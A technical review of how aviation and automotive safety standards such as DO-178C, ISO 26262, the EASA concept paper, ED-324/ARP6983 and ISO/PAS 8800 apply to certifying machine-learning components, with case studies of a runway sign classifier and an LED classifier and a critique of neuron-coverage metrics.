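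The integration concern is closely related to AFE 87's point about redundancy. Suppose a conventional landing computer receives a position from a network. Even if the network's positions are within tolerance 99 per cent of the time, the computer cannot determine from that figure whether the current one is. The computer's designers must decide how to handle a plausible but wrong position, even if both components work as intended.

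Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports the document's conclusion that existing aeronautical standards are not adequate for certifying artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems. This does not mean that every objective in those standards fails. The six concerns do not distinguish objectives that developers can adapt from those they cannot satisfy, or identify what already works, such as version control for a weights file. The statement is therefore more useful for deciding what a new standard should cover than for telling an applicant which parts of DO-178C to follow.

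The committee narrowed its first standard to machine learning, leaving other kinds of artificial intelligence for later, and excluded models that learn in operation. It also formed subgroups for data, model design, implementation, system safety and changes to existing models.

### The DEEL white paper

The third group was the certification workgroup of DEEL, a research programme on dependable and explainable learning run under the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry. It produced the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The contributors included engineers from Airbus, the automotive supplier Continental and the French defence procurement agency, DGA. They developed their views in workshops where certification and machine learning specialists could learn about each other's fields.

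Delseny and colleagues organise the problem by the properties a system should have and the challenges of demonstrating them, rather than by the clauses of one standard. This suits a group from several industries, because a finding about a DO-178C objective may have no counterpart in ISO 26262. Aircraft and car engineers can both discuss, for example, whether a neural network that processes camera images still works when the lens is dirty.

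Robustness shows how a property differs from a clause. DO-178C expects robust software to keep working correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. Redman and colleagues give a mathematical definition for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories:

f(x + Δ) = f(x) whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

Here, f(x) is the answer for input x, Δ is a change to the input, ‖Δ‖ is the size of that change, and ε is the size of the largest change that must not affect the answer. Suppose a simple detector reports a runway whenever a score x is above 0.5, and ε is 0.1. At x = 0.7, the changed score stays between 0.6 and 0.8, so the answer remains "runway". At x = 0.55, a change of −0.1 lowers the score to 0.45 and changes the answer.

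Improving the detector cannot remove this problem entirely. Any classifier that can give two different answers must have a boundary between them, and inputs close to that boundary will fail the test. A standard must therefore specify the inputs around which the answer should stay the same.

For a model that estimates a quantity, such as a runway's angle, Redman and colleagues use a different condition:

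|f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ K‖Δ‖

The constant K limits how much the output may change for a given change in the input. This condition can hold everywhere, but a lower K is not always better. With K = 0, the estimate would never change, even as the aircraft turned.

Starting from properties exposes questions like these, which a verdict on a single clause can hide. But a property alone does not establish what value of ε to use, how many images to check or how much more evidence Level A needs than Level D. DO-178C's tables at least specify which objectives apply at each level. The committee's list has features of both approaches because it started from named standards but includes concerns, such as explainability and representative data, that do not belong to any single clause.

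The three groups overlapped, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Airbus took part in all three, and Gabreau sat on the joint committee and contributed to the white paper. Redman and colleagues also say that AVSI members promoted the creation of the standards committees and intended to contribute to them. The groups' agreement is better evidence of what the industry was prepared to support than that three groups made the same discovery separately.

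### How industry members read the concerns in 2025

Bezzecchi and colleagues work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. In their view, AFE 87 and the Statement of Concerns established that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. They list five difficulties: defining requirements, tracing them to weights, verifying the network adequately, showing that it is robust and generalises, and preserving its behaviour on the onboard computer. The last difficulty is not a separate item in their summary of the 2021 concerns.

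They also describe machine learning as more predictable than the AFE 87 members did. They write that model outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that a model responds consistently to similar inputs. A frozen network does respond consistently to identical inputs, but similar inputs can produce outputs its developers didn't expect. Redman and colleagues show an image of a butterfly that a classifier labels as a hook or a claw after changes too small for most people to notice.

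According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA and the FAA have both endorsed the concerns but disagree about how to proceed. EASA has published general objectives before approving the first systems. The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications and agree on evidence for each. It also worries that the proposed standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. Kurd, Kelly and Austin made a similar objection to the 1996 proposal for certifying neural networks.

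### A supplement or a new standard

A machine learning supplement to DO-178C would have been a natural choice, because the standard already has supplements for other techniques, and applicants and regulators know its software levels and objectives. The supplement could, for example, have replaced structural coverage for the learned function with a measure of how well the tests cover operating conditions. Applicants would also have had fewer separate documents to reconcile.

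The argument for a new standard starts with the fact that a trained model can be implemented in hardware as well as software. Suppose developers first run the trained runway detector as a program on a processor and later move it to a chip with configurable circuits. DO-178C covers the first version, but DO-254 covers the circuits in the second. Most questions about the images, labels and training are the same in both cases. If the objectives for this work were in a DO-178C supplement, the hardware team would need a second supplement or would have to borrow objectives from a software standard.

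Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an additional layer between system development and the software and hardware standards. They compare it to DO-297, which covers aircraft functions that share computing equipment. System engineers assign a function to the machine learning component, whose developers specify and collect data, train a model and verify it. The developers then pass implementation requirements to software or hardware engineers, who follow DO-178C or DO-254 unchanged. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) present the draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as working alongside DO-178C and its supplements.

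The layer also puts questions about data at a more suitable level. DO-178C takes system requirements as given, so it can guide an engineer implementing "detect runways in light snow", but it does not establish how much snow the system should handle or whether the images represent those conditions. The layer also allows one standard to serve both aircraft and air traffic systems, which EASA considers a condition for recognising the standard.

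Adding a layer creates another boundary where errors can occur. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers have to assess whether the implemented model still matches the trained one after integration, because checking individual software or hardware items cannot establish this. If a runway detector works during training but misses runways once installed on an aircraft, the cause could be a rounded weight, an incorrectly resized image or a delay in the camera. The machine learning, software and hardware teams could each have met their own objectives without finding the problem.

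Because DO-178C is unchanged, developers must still meet its structural coverage objective for the inference code, while the new standard has to provide for evidence about unintended behaviour in the weights. A supplement to DO-178C could have stated explicitly that this evidence replaces structural coverage for the weights. On balance, a separate standard is the better fit because the same trained model can be implemented in software or hardware, but it takes longer to produce. The committee originally planned to publish the first issue by mid-2023, and Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* still described it as under development in 2026.

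Redman and colleagues had pointed to a third possibility, the FAA's Overarching Properties initiative, which would replace prescriptive objectives with an argument for three properties. "Intent" means that the defined behaviour is what people want, "correctness" that the implementation matches it, and "innocuity" that anything extra in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety. For the runway detector, innocuity would allow the network to respond to hangars as long as this could not cause a dangerous error. This requirement is closer to the purpose of structural coverage than a report of which code was executed. But the applicant would still have to prove innocuity for a network nobody can interpret, and Redman and colleagues say the industry lacks an accepted way to justify how much confidence such an argument deserves.

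## Meeting existing DO-178C objectives at low criticality

While the joint committee drafted a new standard, Dmitriev and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center tried to show how a neural network could meet the existing DO-178C objectives. They wanted a route that applicants could use immediately, because consensus standards take years to write. They kept the objectives unchanged and restricted the system to frozen networks at software level D, where a failure has only minor effects. They concluded that, under these restrictions, an applicant can meet every applicable objective in DO-178C, in the system and hardware standards ARP4754A and DO-254, and in DO-331, the supplement on model-based development.

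### A network that finds airport signs

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, applies the group's workflow to a hypothetical Runway Sign Classifier, which finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The YOLOv2 network receives each image at 128 by 128 pixels, draws a box around every sign and classifies the sign as a mandatory instruction (red background) or information (yellow background). Ordinary character-recognition software then reads the text.

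Three versions of the product use the same network design:

| Use | Why it has this level | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Reads signs aloud to the pilot | The pilot can still see the signs and controls the aircraft | D |
| Warns of signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if the pilot does not react | The system can act, but the pilot can override it | C |
| Guides an autonomous aircraft along the taxiways | The network's output feeds directly into control of the aircraft | B or A |

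The same trained network could therefore pass in one version and fail in another, because the standard demands different evidence.

### Where the network fits among the requirements

In this workflow, engineers train the network at system level, before the DO-178C software processes begin. They then hand it over as a finished design, much as they would a control algorithm drawn in a modelling tool. DO-331 includes an example of this arrangement.

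| DO-178C item | Counterpart in the workflow |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Written requirements for the network and, in the case study, the training images |
| Low-level requirements | The trained network, including its weights |
| Source code | Code for the network's arithmetic, with a mathematical library that may need its own written requirements |

Counting the training images as requirements could have made the data its own specification, one of the dangers raised in the Statement of Concerns. The group avoided this by having reviewers compare the images with the written requirements.

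DO-331 allows the written requirements to count as both system requirements and high-level software requirements. This automatically meets two level D objectives, that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and that they are traceable to them.

The case study shows how this can hide a mismatch between the system's requirements and the network's. The system must recognise a sign less than 75 metres away, but the network's requirements cover only signs 10 to 30 pixels high. With a fixed camera, a sign's height in pixels is roughly inversely proportional to its distance. If a sign is 10 pixels high at 75 metres, it is about 30 pixels high at 25 metres, and the network would not have to recognise it any closer than that. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the system figures arbitrarily, so the mismatch does no harm here. In a real project, a compliance review between the two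 sets of requirements ought to catch it, and under this workflow that review would have to happen under ARP4754A.

### Why level D is easier

Of the 26 objectives at level D, 13 concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and certification liaison, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider achievable for machine learning at any level. They exclude two more, on partitioning and parameter data files, because all the software in their example is level D and they do not store the weights in such a file. In the case study, they addressed eight of the remaining 11, running the tests on a PC, and left three to conventional methods: developing the architecture, producing and loading the object code, and checking that it works on the target computer.

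None of the 11 objectives requires understanding the weights. Reviewers read the written requirements, and testers run the program and check its behaviour against them. The objectives that the group considers unachievable, such as tracing low-level requirements, begin at level C, as does structural coverage. Level D has no objective for developing source code. The positive verdict therefore depends heavily on which objectives the standard requires at level C but not at level D.

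For hardware, Dmitriev and colleagues likewise found no extra level D objectives for graphics processors in EASA's guidance, so they would treat them like any other commercial processors. The obstacles discussed in the appendix to CoDANN II mostly concern evidence that level D does not require.

### What the tests showed

The group used the FlightGear flight simulator to generate 500 synthetic images at four American airports, and set aside 30 per cent for testing. They added about 50 real frames, many from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network had to score at least 95 per cent and scored above 99 per cent on the combined test images.

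This result is weaker than it looks. Dmitriev and colleagues shuffled the synthetic images before dividing them, so the network could have trained on the same signs that appeared in the tests. When it failed on test images, they looked for the causes, corrected or added data, and retrained it until it passed, so the test set was no longer independent. They also trained the network further on the real images after testing on them, and do not say whether the final score came before or after this step.

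Fifty real images are also too few to establish the required score. Even if the network had made no mistakes on 50 independent images, its error rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing an error rate below 5 per cent would require at least 59 images without a mistake.

The scoring rules leave further gaps. Dmitriev and colleagues divide the number of correct detections by the number of real signs and call the result precision, though most researchers call it recall. A network that found every sign and also reported 20 imaginary ones would score 100 per cent. The robustness tests catch some false alarms by including text on objects that are not signs. But they also accept "no detection" when a sign is in poor light or visibility, so a network that never reported anything would pass every robustness test.

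None of these weaknesses clearly violates a level D objective. One objective is that tests cover the high-level requirements. To show this, the group sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, and reviewers confirmed that every requirement had a test.

### Whether compliance is enough

The main objection is that an applicant can meet the level D objectives and still leave much of the learned behaviour unexamined. Suppose the network has learned to treat any red rectangle as a mandatory instruction sign. It would pass its tests if the images contained no red vans or doors, and no level D objective would require the team to look for this behaviour.

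But a hand-written program with the same rule could also pass. Level D requires less evidence for all software because the consequences of failure are small, so it would be inconsistent to demand more from a network that only reads signs aloud.

This is a good defence of the verdict, but the two cases are not quite equal. A programmer who wrote the red-rectangle rule would know about it, and a colleague could find it by reading the code, even though level D does not require a code review. Nobody has that informal knowledge of a trained network, so the same formal evidence provides less assurance, and it matters more that failures are minor. If pilots came to rely on the voice and stopped looking for signs, level D might be too low. The case study did not include a formal safety assessment, which could have tested whether failures would be minor.

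The group also did not claim that regulators had accepted the argument. The abstract of its talk, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, acknowledges that there was no recognised means of compliance for machine learning, "even of low criticality".

### What level C adds

For level C, *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes combining changes to the system's architecture with extra verification of the data and network. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to the version that warns the pilot and can brake.

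Dmitriev and colleagues added a second network, Faster R-CNN, with a different structure. A different person developed it in a different programming language and trained it on images from another simulator, X-Plane. A monitor compares the two networks' outputs and marks the result invalid if they disagree. They argue that this lets developers build each network to level D while the whole system reaches level C.

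Of the 36 objectives that level C adds, the study assesses 20, plus three from DO-331, and leaves the rest to conventional methods.

| Objectives | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, design and simulation cases | 14 | Peer review and tests of the networks |
| Testing of object code, including test procedures and results | 4 | Tests of the networks instead of code on the target computer |
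| Derived low-level requirements, their traceability to high-level requirements, test coverage of low-level requirements, and statement coverage | 4 | Justified by the two networks and the monitor |
| Data and control coupling between components | 1 | Conventional methods, not carried out |

Dmitriev and colleagues attribute five objectives to the architecture in their text, but their table assigns one of them, data and control coupling, to conventional methods. They have no direct evidence from the networks for the other four. They consider it infeasible in practice to identify derived requirements in a trained network, find no relevant measure of how well tests cover such a network, and regard structural coverage as unrepresentative. The architecture offers a reason to accept the system without this evidence.

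Some of the 14 positive verdicts are also generous. For example, the group claims that the low-level requirements conform to standards because colleagues reviewed the networks. Reviewers can check the number and type of layers, but they cannot read requirements from the weights.

### What the monitor can catch

The monitor checks that both networks report the same class of sign and that the area their boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.32. For example, if two boxes are equally tall and 40 pixels wide, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share a width of 20 pixels and together cover 60. The result is 0.33, so the monitor accepts boxes that are offset by half their width. The group chose the threshold to keep the output available more than 95 per cent of the time, not to limit the rate of undetected errors.

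If one network reports a sign that isn't there, the monitor blocks the output and prevents unnecessary braking. But it also blocks a correct warning if one network detects a sign and the other misses it. If each network independently missed 2 per cent of signs, the system would fail to report about 4 per cent (1 − 0.98²). The invalid flag could tell the pilot that the system was unavailable, but it would not help if both networks missed the sign, because they would agree.

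The argument for redundancy depends on how often the two networks make the same mistake, which the study does not report. Faster R-CNN scored 100 per cent on its own test images, so that test provided no errors to compare. Using two simulators makes some shared errors less likely, but both data sets had the same data requirements. These specified images taken 10 to 16 metres from a sign, although the system requirement still extended to 75 metres.

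To check the data, the group developed DataTrace, a tool that links image labels to the written data requirements. Its output for one data set lists 228 images in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow. That totals 480, but the data set has at least 552 images, so at least 72 have no weather label. The tool helps find such gaps, but the published table counts each condition separately, so it does not show whether any image combines snow with dusk.

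### Which tools need qualification

According to Rapita Systems, a tool needs qualification if developers use it to meet an objective and do not verify its output. The required rigour depends on what the tool does and on the software level. Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues reviewed the existing classifications in *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (2023) and proposed extending the criteria for tools that manage data or train models. They think qualification can compensate for some gaps in verifying the network. The level C study lists qualifying data traceability tools as future work.

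For the sign classifier, the labelling script may deserve more attention than the training software. Tests can reveal a badly trained network, even if the training software caused the fault. But the script that controls FlightGear calculates the reference boxes for both the training and test images. If it placed every box 5 pixels too far left, the network would learn the error and the tests would miss it. The second network, trained on separately labelled images, would place its boxes slightly differently, but for boxes 40 pixels wide the overlap score would still be 35/45 = 0.78, well above the monitor's threshold. The risk is realistic, because Dmitriev and colleagues found imprecise boxes in their synthetic data while investigating test failures.

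### Later attempts

In 2023, the group still listed the autonomous version, at level B or A, as future work. A different team, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, built a prototype that identifies the colour of an LED from its electrical properties (*ML meets aerospace*). It could control cabin lighting at level D or emergency lighting at level A.

Luettig and colleagues stored the weights as parameter data, the option Dmitriev and colleagues had rejected for large networks. It is more plausible here because the classifier has only one hidden layer and a few inputs. Although the classifier scored perfectly on the training and validation data, it misidentified every motor and every empty connection as an LED, usually with almost complete confidence. They added another network to reject unfamiliar devices before classification.

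They assessed the system mainly against EASA's guidance and the Overarching Properties. The system met key objectives in EASA's guidance, but they concluded that current aerospace standards did not directly apply to machine learning. They also reported in 2024 that no commercial aircraft contained AI components. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposed automating part of the certification work, again only at low criticality.

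## Where the analyses agree and disagree

The analyses are hard to compare directly because they cover different safety standards and divide them into different units. Jacklin, and Wilkinson and colleagues in their FAA study, asked whether each item is harder to satisfy for a learning system than for ordinary software. A harder item may still be achievable. Balduzzi and colleagues judged whole tables of DO-178C, while Dmitriev and colleagues judged single objectives. Salay and Czarnecki judged clauses of ISO 26262, which appear below beside the DO-178C objectives most similar in purpose.

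In the table, "adapted" means "met after adaptation". "Excused" means the authors relied on the system's architecture instead of direct evidence. A blank means the study gave no verdict.

| Items | Jacklin (adaptive) | Wilkinson and colleagues (adaptive) | Redman and colleagues (general) | Salay and Czarnecki (supervised learning) | Balduzzi and colleagues (frozen) | Dmitriev and colleagues (frozen, levels D and C) | Luettig and colleagues (frozen, levels D and A) |
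|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, configuration management, quality assurance | Plans and lifecycle data harder | | | | Planning adapted; the rest met | Met | |
| High-level requirements | Harder | Harder | | Adapted | Met | Met | Adapted |
| Low-level requirements and design | No harder | Harder | May fail | Not satisfiable directly | Adapted | Not required at D; partly excused at C | Adapted, with a gap left |
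| Coding rules and code review | | Rules possibly no harder; review harder | May fail | Rules not applicable; review needs a readable model | Adapted | Not required at D; conventional methods at C | |
| Requirements-based and robustness testing | Harder | Harder | May fail | Adapted | Adapted | Met | Adapted; sufficiency unknown |
| Structural coverage | | Harder | Fails its intent | Adapted | Adapted | Not required at D; excused at C | No accepted measure |
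| Integration on target hardware | | Harder | May fail | Met | Adapted | Conventional methods | Met on existing processors; hard on AI chips |
| Tool qualification | | Hard for some tools | | | Less need after re-testing | Criteria need extending | Criteria fit poorly |

### Verdicts that recur

Management items still apply to frozen networks. Balduzzi and colleagues and Dmitriev and colleagues both find that the usual configuration management and quality assurance processes work, although plans must also cover data and training. Jacklin's doubts about planning concerned controllers that learn in flight, for which there was no approved plan to copy. However, only three of the seven studies judged these items, and meeting them provides little evidence of what a network does.

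Items about code lose their object, because a set of weights has no pointers or variable names.

The most serious failure is in the refinement from requirements to implementation, where both standards expect engineers to check every step. Salay and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that engineers can still check some of these steps. Engineers can trace an abstract requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a hazard, and they can write detailed requirements for the training data and check the data against them. But they have no comparable way to check the step from the data to the model's answers on new inputs.

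The LED classifier built by Luettig and colleagues is a small example of the gap between written requirements and training data. They required the system to identify the colour of every known LED and return an error for anything unknown. Their data set held 1,600 electrical curves covering four colours, with 20 LEDs per colour and 20 measurements per LED. Later test data turned out to include a different type of green LED, whose curve resembled that of a blue one. The classifier identified it as blue, and the network meant to reject unfamiliar devices accepted it. Nothing in the training data ruled out this error, even though it violated the written requirement.

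### Why the verdicts differ

An assumption that two studies share cannot fully explain why they disagree, so checking for shared assumptions is a rough test of each explanation.

The findings depend heavily on software level. Dmitriev and colleagues found every applicable objective achievable at level D but had no direct evidence for four at level C. They think an applicant can comply with DO-178C, while Luettig and colleagues think current standards do not directly apply. Much of this apparent dispute comes from the difference in level, because Luettig and colleagues' LED classifier was meant for level A as well as level D.

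Most of the disagreement about testing arises because some papers study frozen systems and others study adaptive ones. In *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj argue that DO-178C's requirements-based testing is difficult to apply to adaptive systems because it relies on the assumption that the software does not adapt. A frozen network satisfies that assumption. This distinction does not explain the disagreement about structural coverage, which occurs among studies of frozen networks, or the one about traceability, where Jacklin disagrees with Wilkinson and colleagues even though both studied controllers that learn.

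Analysts mean different things by "the implementation". Jacklin appears to have judged the learning algorithm's code, while Wilkinson and colleagues appear to have judged the behaviour the algorithm acquires. Henriksson and colleagues' two experts appear to have judged the training tools, and Salay and Czarnecki the trained model.

The same choice determines which requirements fail. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, which nobody can read. Luettig and colleagues use the data instead, so reviewers can look at 1,600 curves and trace each to a written requirement. However, the data are incomplete as low-level requirements. Under DO-178C, such requirements should leave the programmer nothing to decide, but the 1,600 curves don't fully determine the network's output for a new curve, which also depends on the network's layout, the training algorithm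 and the random starting weights.

Tool qualification raises a similar problem. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that testing the final network reduces the need to trust the training tools. Luettig and colleagues are more concerned with data management tools, which store the data and test results that the evidence depends on. The existing criteria fit these tools poorly because they neither put code into the aircraft nor automate a check. Developers could avoid qualifying a tool by checking its output, but with thousands of data sets they would need another tool to do the checking, and that tool would need qualification. Both positions are reasonable, because tests can expose bad training only if the test data is labeled correctly.

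For target hardware, the choice of computer matters more than any of these causes. Luettig and colleagues see no need for a new approach, apart from limits on memory and speed, if the network runs as ordinary software on an existing avionics processor. A dedicated AI chip would have to meet the avionics module's highest level, typically A, if it is inside the module, but only the level of the function it serves if it is outside.

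### Structural coverage and neuron-based measures

The choice between reading an objective literally and reading it for its intent explains only part of the disagreement about structural coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues read the objective literally when they call it achievable but unrepresentative. Salay and Czarnecki consider its intent and think that neuron-based measures could achieve it. Luettig and colleagues also consider its intent, but they call neuron coverage ineffective. Whether such measures work is an empirical question, and researchers have continued to collect evidence on it.

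Salay and Czarnecki meant neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates, and a version of MC/DC that Sun, Huang and Kroening proposed in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). This version treats each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Tests must show that each condition can affect the decision independently. Two adjacent 1,000-neuron layers contain a million condition-decision pairs, so full coverage is difficult.

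*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) predicts that measures of this kind are more likely than others to enter certification procedures because they resemble the ones engineers already use. The prediction may be right, but the resemblance is not evidence that the measures work. Cheng and colleagues object in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* that nobody can assign a meaning to a neuron, and their objection applies to all of these measures.

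Researchers already doubted the effectiveness of neuron coverage by 2021. The main criticism, according to the systematic literature review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021), is that a test set can easily score highly without showing that the network is resilient. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys later experiments, some of which found no strong positive correlation between coverage and the qualities it was supposed to indicate.

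*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova et al., 2026) examines Neural Coverage (NLC), one of the most advanced coverage measures. NLC measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score.

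NLC deals with this by counting a test only if it raises the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of ±5 run first, all four count and the score is 62.5. If the tests with outputs of ±10 run first, the other two do not count and the score is 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so an applicant could not report a percentage or show that testing was complete.

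Plain neuron coverage avoids these faults by using a threshold, but someone has to choose it. If two neurons have peak outputs of 0.3 and 0.6 over the test set, coverage is 100 per cent with a threshold of 0.25 and 50 per cent with a threshold of 0.5. An applicant could therefore raise coverage by lowering the threshold, without adding a test.

In *Antidote or Placebo*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. They call the measures "largely a placebo" for revealing adversarial errors, which are caused by inputs altered to mislead a network. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with noise, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new, not from their revealing errors. The measures were better at indicating how varied a test set was, tracking the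 diversity of inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests produced slightly more adversarial inputs. The increase is given as 4.56 per cent in the abstract and 3.35 per cent in the introduction.

These results come from language models, so they may not carry over exactly to a runway detector. Kim and colleagues also argue that a test set's coverage differs from its ability to reveal faults. In ordinary software, a single failing test reveals a fault but covers less code than a broad set of tests that all pass. Poor sensitivity to errors is therefore not enough reason to reject a coverage measure.

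Structural coverage under DO-178C is meant to help engineers find missing tests or unintended behaviour. A low neuron coverage score might indicate that the test images are too similar, but it would not show which images to add. Checking the data directly is more useful, because an empty category for snow shows engineers what to collect. Neither check would find an unintended behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. Neuron-based measures alone therefore cannot satisfy the intent of structural coverage. Salay and Czarnecki's verdict was a reasonable hope in 2018, but the later evidence favours Luettig and colleagues.

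### Black-box testing with and without a specification

In 2017, Salay and colleagues classed most black-box methods as directly usable, because the tester need not know how the unit works. A year later, Salay and Czarnecki calculated that testing loses about half its weighted methods if there is no specification. These findings are compatible because the 2017 paper covers only whether a method depends on how developers built the unit, while the 2018 report also covers whether it depends on a specification.

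Boundary value analysis can be applied to a machine-learned detector only where a requirement defines the boundary. If the detector must find pedestrians within 10 metres, a tester can place people at 9.9 and 10.1 metres without knowing anything about the weights. But the tester cannot choose images just inside and just outside the category "pedestrian", because no requirement defines where that category ends.

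Methods for deriving test cases are only partly applicable given a partial specification, although Salay and Czarnecki say they are directly applicable. In their example, nothing 8 feet tall or taller may count as a pedestrian. A test on an 8.1-foot object can fail because the only permitted answer is "no", but tests on most 7.9-foot objects cannot fail because the specification permits either answer.

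The figure of one half also describes the situation before developers try to close any gaps. According to the 2018 report, unit testing is generally applicable once they have written a partial specification and requirements for the data. Labels also give the tester an expected result, because a person can say whether a particular image shows a pedestrian without having a rule that covers every image. Dmitriev and colleagues could test their sign classifier this way.

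Labels do not show which images a test set should include or how many are enough. The 2017 verdict is therefore right about running tests, but the 2018 score better reflects how hard it is to choose them.

Luettig and colleagues describe how European aviation rules set the amount of testing for landing in poor visibility. An applicant can demonstrate performance with at least 46 successful approaches, at a confidence level of 90 per cent. If the approaches are independent and none fails, this implies a failure rate below about 5 per cent. The flight tests must also cover a range of weights, wind speeds and ground facilities. A similar rule could set the size of a network's test set, but it would still need a list of conditions to cover and a way to count independent images.

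### Whether the selection of studies is fair

Other researchers' bibliographies provide one check on the choice of studies. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki listed earlier work on certifying neural networks by Pullum et al., Bedford et al. and Kurd et al., as well as Spanfelner et al.'s analysis of ISO 26262. The main omission from the table is a study of ISO 26262 by Martin et al., which examines the complexity of automated driving rather than machine learning in particular. Like the table, Borg et al.'s literature review shows a move from adaptive flight controllers to cars.

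*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* is a useful check on the conclusion about coverage because a systematic search leaves less room for picking convenient papers. However, it cannot confirm the table row by row because its discussion of testing is organized by technique rather than by the clauses of a standard. The seven columns are also not fully independent, since Redman and colleagues' project included members from Honeywell, whose engineers had carried out the FAA study, and the later authors had read much of the earlier work.

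The applications are less representative of research on AI in aerospace. Luettig and colleagues selected 70 articles on the subject from 246, published between 2014 and 2024. Flight management and operation accounted for 39 per cent, predictive maintenance for 34 per cent, security and surveillance for 23 per cent, and air traffic management for 4 per cent. The aviation analyses in the table mostly concern flight control, landing and taxiing. None uses predictive maintenance as its main example, although the LED classifier also estimates wear.

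These percentages count articles, not products, but the omission could affect the verdicts. A network that predicts when a pump will fail uses readings such as pressure and temperature. Engineers know the ranges of these readings, and they can compare the network's forecast with how long the pump lasts. High-level requirements and test results may be easier to establish for such a network than for a camera system, though its weights would be just as hard to trace.

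## New objectives written to fill the gaps

EASA, the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, and ISO have drawn on gap analyses to write new requirements for machine learning. The link is most direct in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), which contains a seven-page annex called "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML". In ISO's August 2024 draft, about six of those pages deal with Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers only guidance, and the requirements are in the main clauses.

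EASA sets out its objectives in a concept paper, the second issue of which (2024) covers Level 1 and 2 applications. These AI levels describe the human's role and are separate from software levels A to E. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with one, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention.

The committee's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, outlines its seventh version. The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. A constituent can contain several software and hardware items or be part of a single item.

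The table pairs four gaps with the work that each document calls for.

| Gap | EASA concept paper | ED-324/ARP6983 draft | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data takes the place of a specification | Define the network's operating conditions and verify the data against quality requirements | Write requirements for the constituent, check that they are complete, and manage the data | Define the input space; specify, verify and maintain the data sets |
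| Nobody can trace requirements to weights | Measure performance on independent data and quantify generalisation | Verify the trained model against its requirements | Derive safety requirements that limit output errors, with measures and thresholds |
| Code coverage does not measure learned behaviour | Show robustness and explain the model's outputs | Verify the model separately from the code | Analyse the safety of the AI system, partly from test results |
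| Training and onboard computers differ | Show that converting the model does not degrade it | Check the implemented model after integration | Follow guidance on the target computer and on analysing differences |

### Requirements for the data

EASA's objective DA-03 requires the applicant to define an operational design domain for the network, meaning the conditions in which it must work. The applicant must also trace these conditions to those of the whole system. Objectives DM-07 and DM-08 cover data quality, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels.

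For the runway detector, the system's operating conditions might be specified only as "daylight". A network that uses a camera needs more detail, such as the sun's height and its direction relative to the lens. If the applicant lists both, reviewers have a specification separate from the data set and can check whether images are missing, such as those with a low sun ahead. Salay and Czarnecki had proposed a similar specification for data sets in 2018.

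DA-03 does not specify how detailed the list should be. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA does not specify tools or methods for meeting its objectives. They developed their own process and tried it on PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a very large table of precalculated advice. Their list was more detailed than others that researchers had defined for the same use.

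Two applicants could therefore both meet DA-03 with very different lists, and the one with the shorter list could more easily show that its data was complete. For example, if an applicant doesn't list the sun's direction, its data set can pass without any examples of a low sun ahead.

The list also describes the conditions around a runway but does not define a runway, so the right answers still come from people who label images. PYCASX avoids this problem because engineers can compare the network's advice with the original table. For camera systems, the new objective closes the gap about which data to collect, but it cannot fully specify the right answer.

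Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the same topic with a life cycle for datasets. Its longest subsection is on dataset safety analysis. Starting that analysis from hazards could give developers a reason to collect more images of wheelchair users at night, which a list of weather and light conditions would not.

### Measured performance instead of traceability

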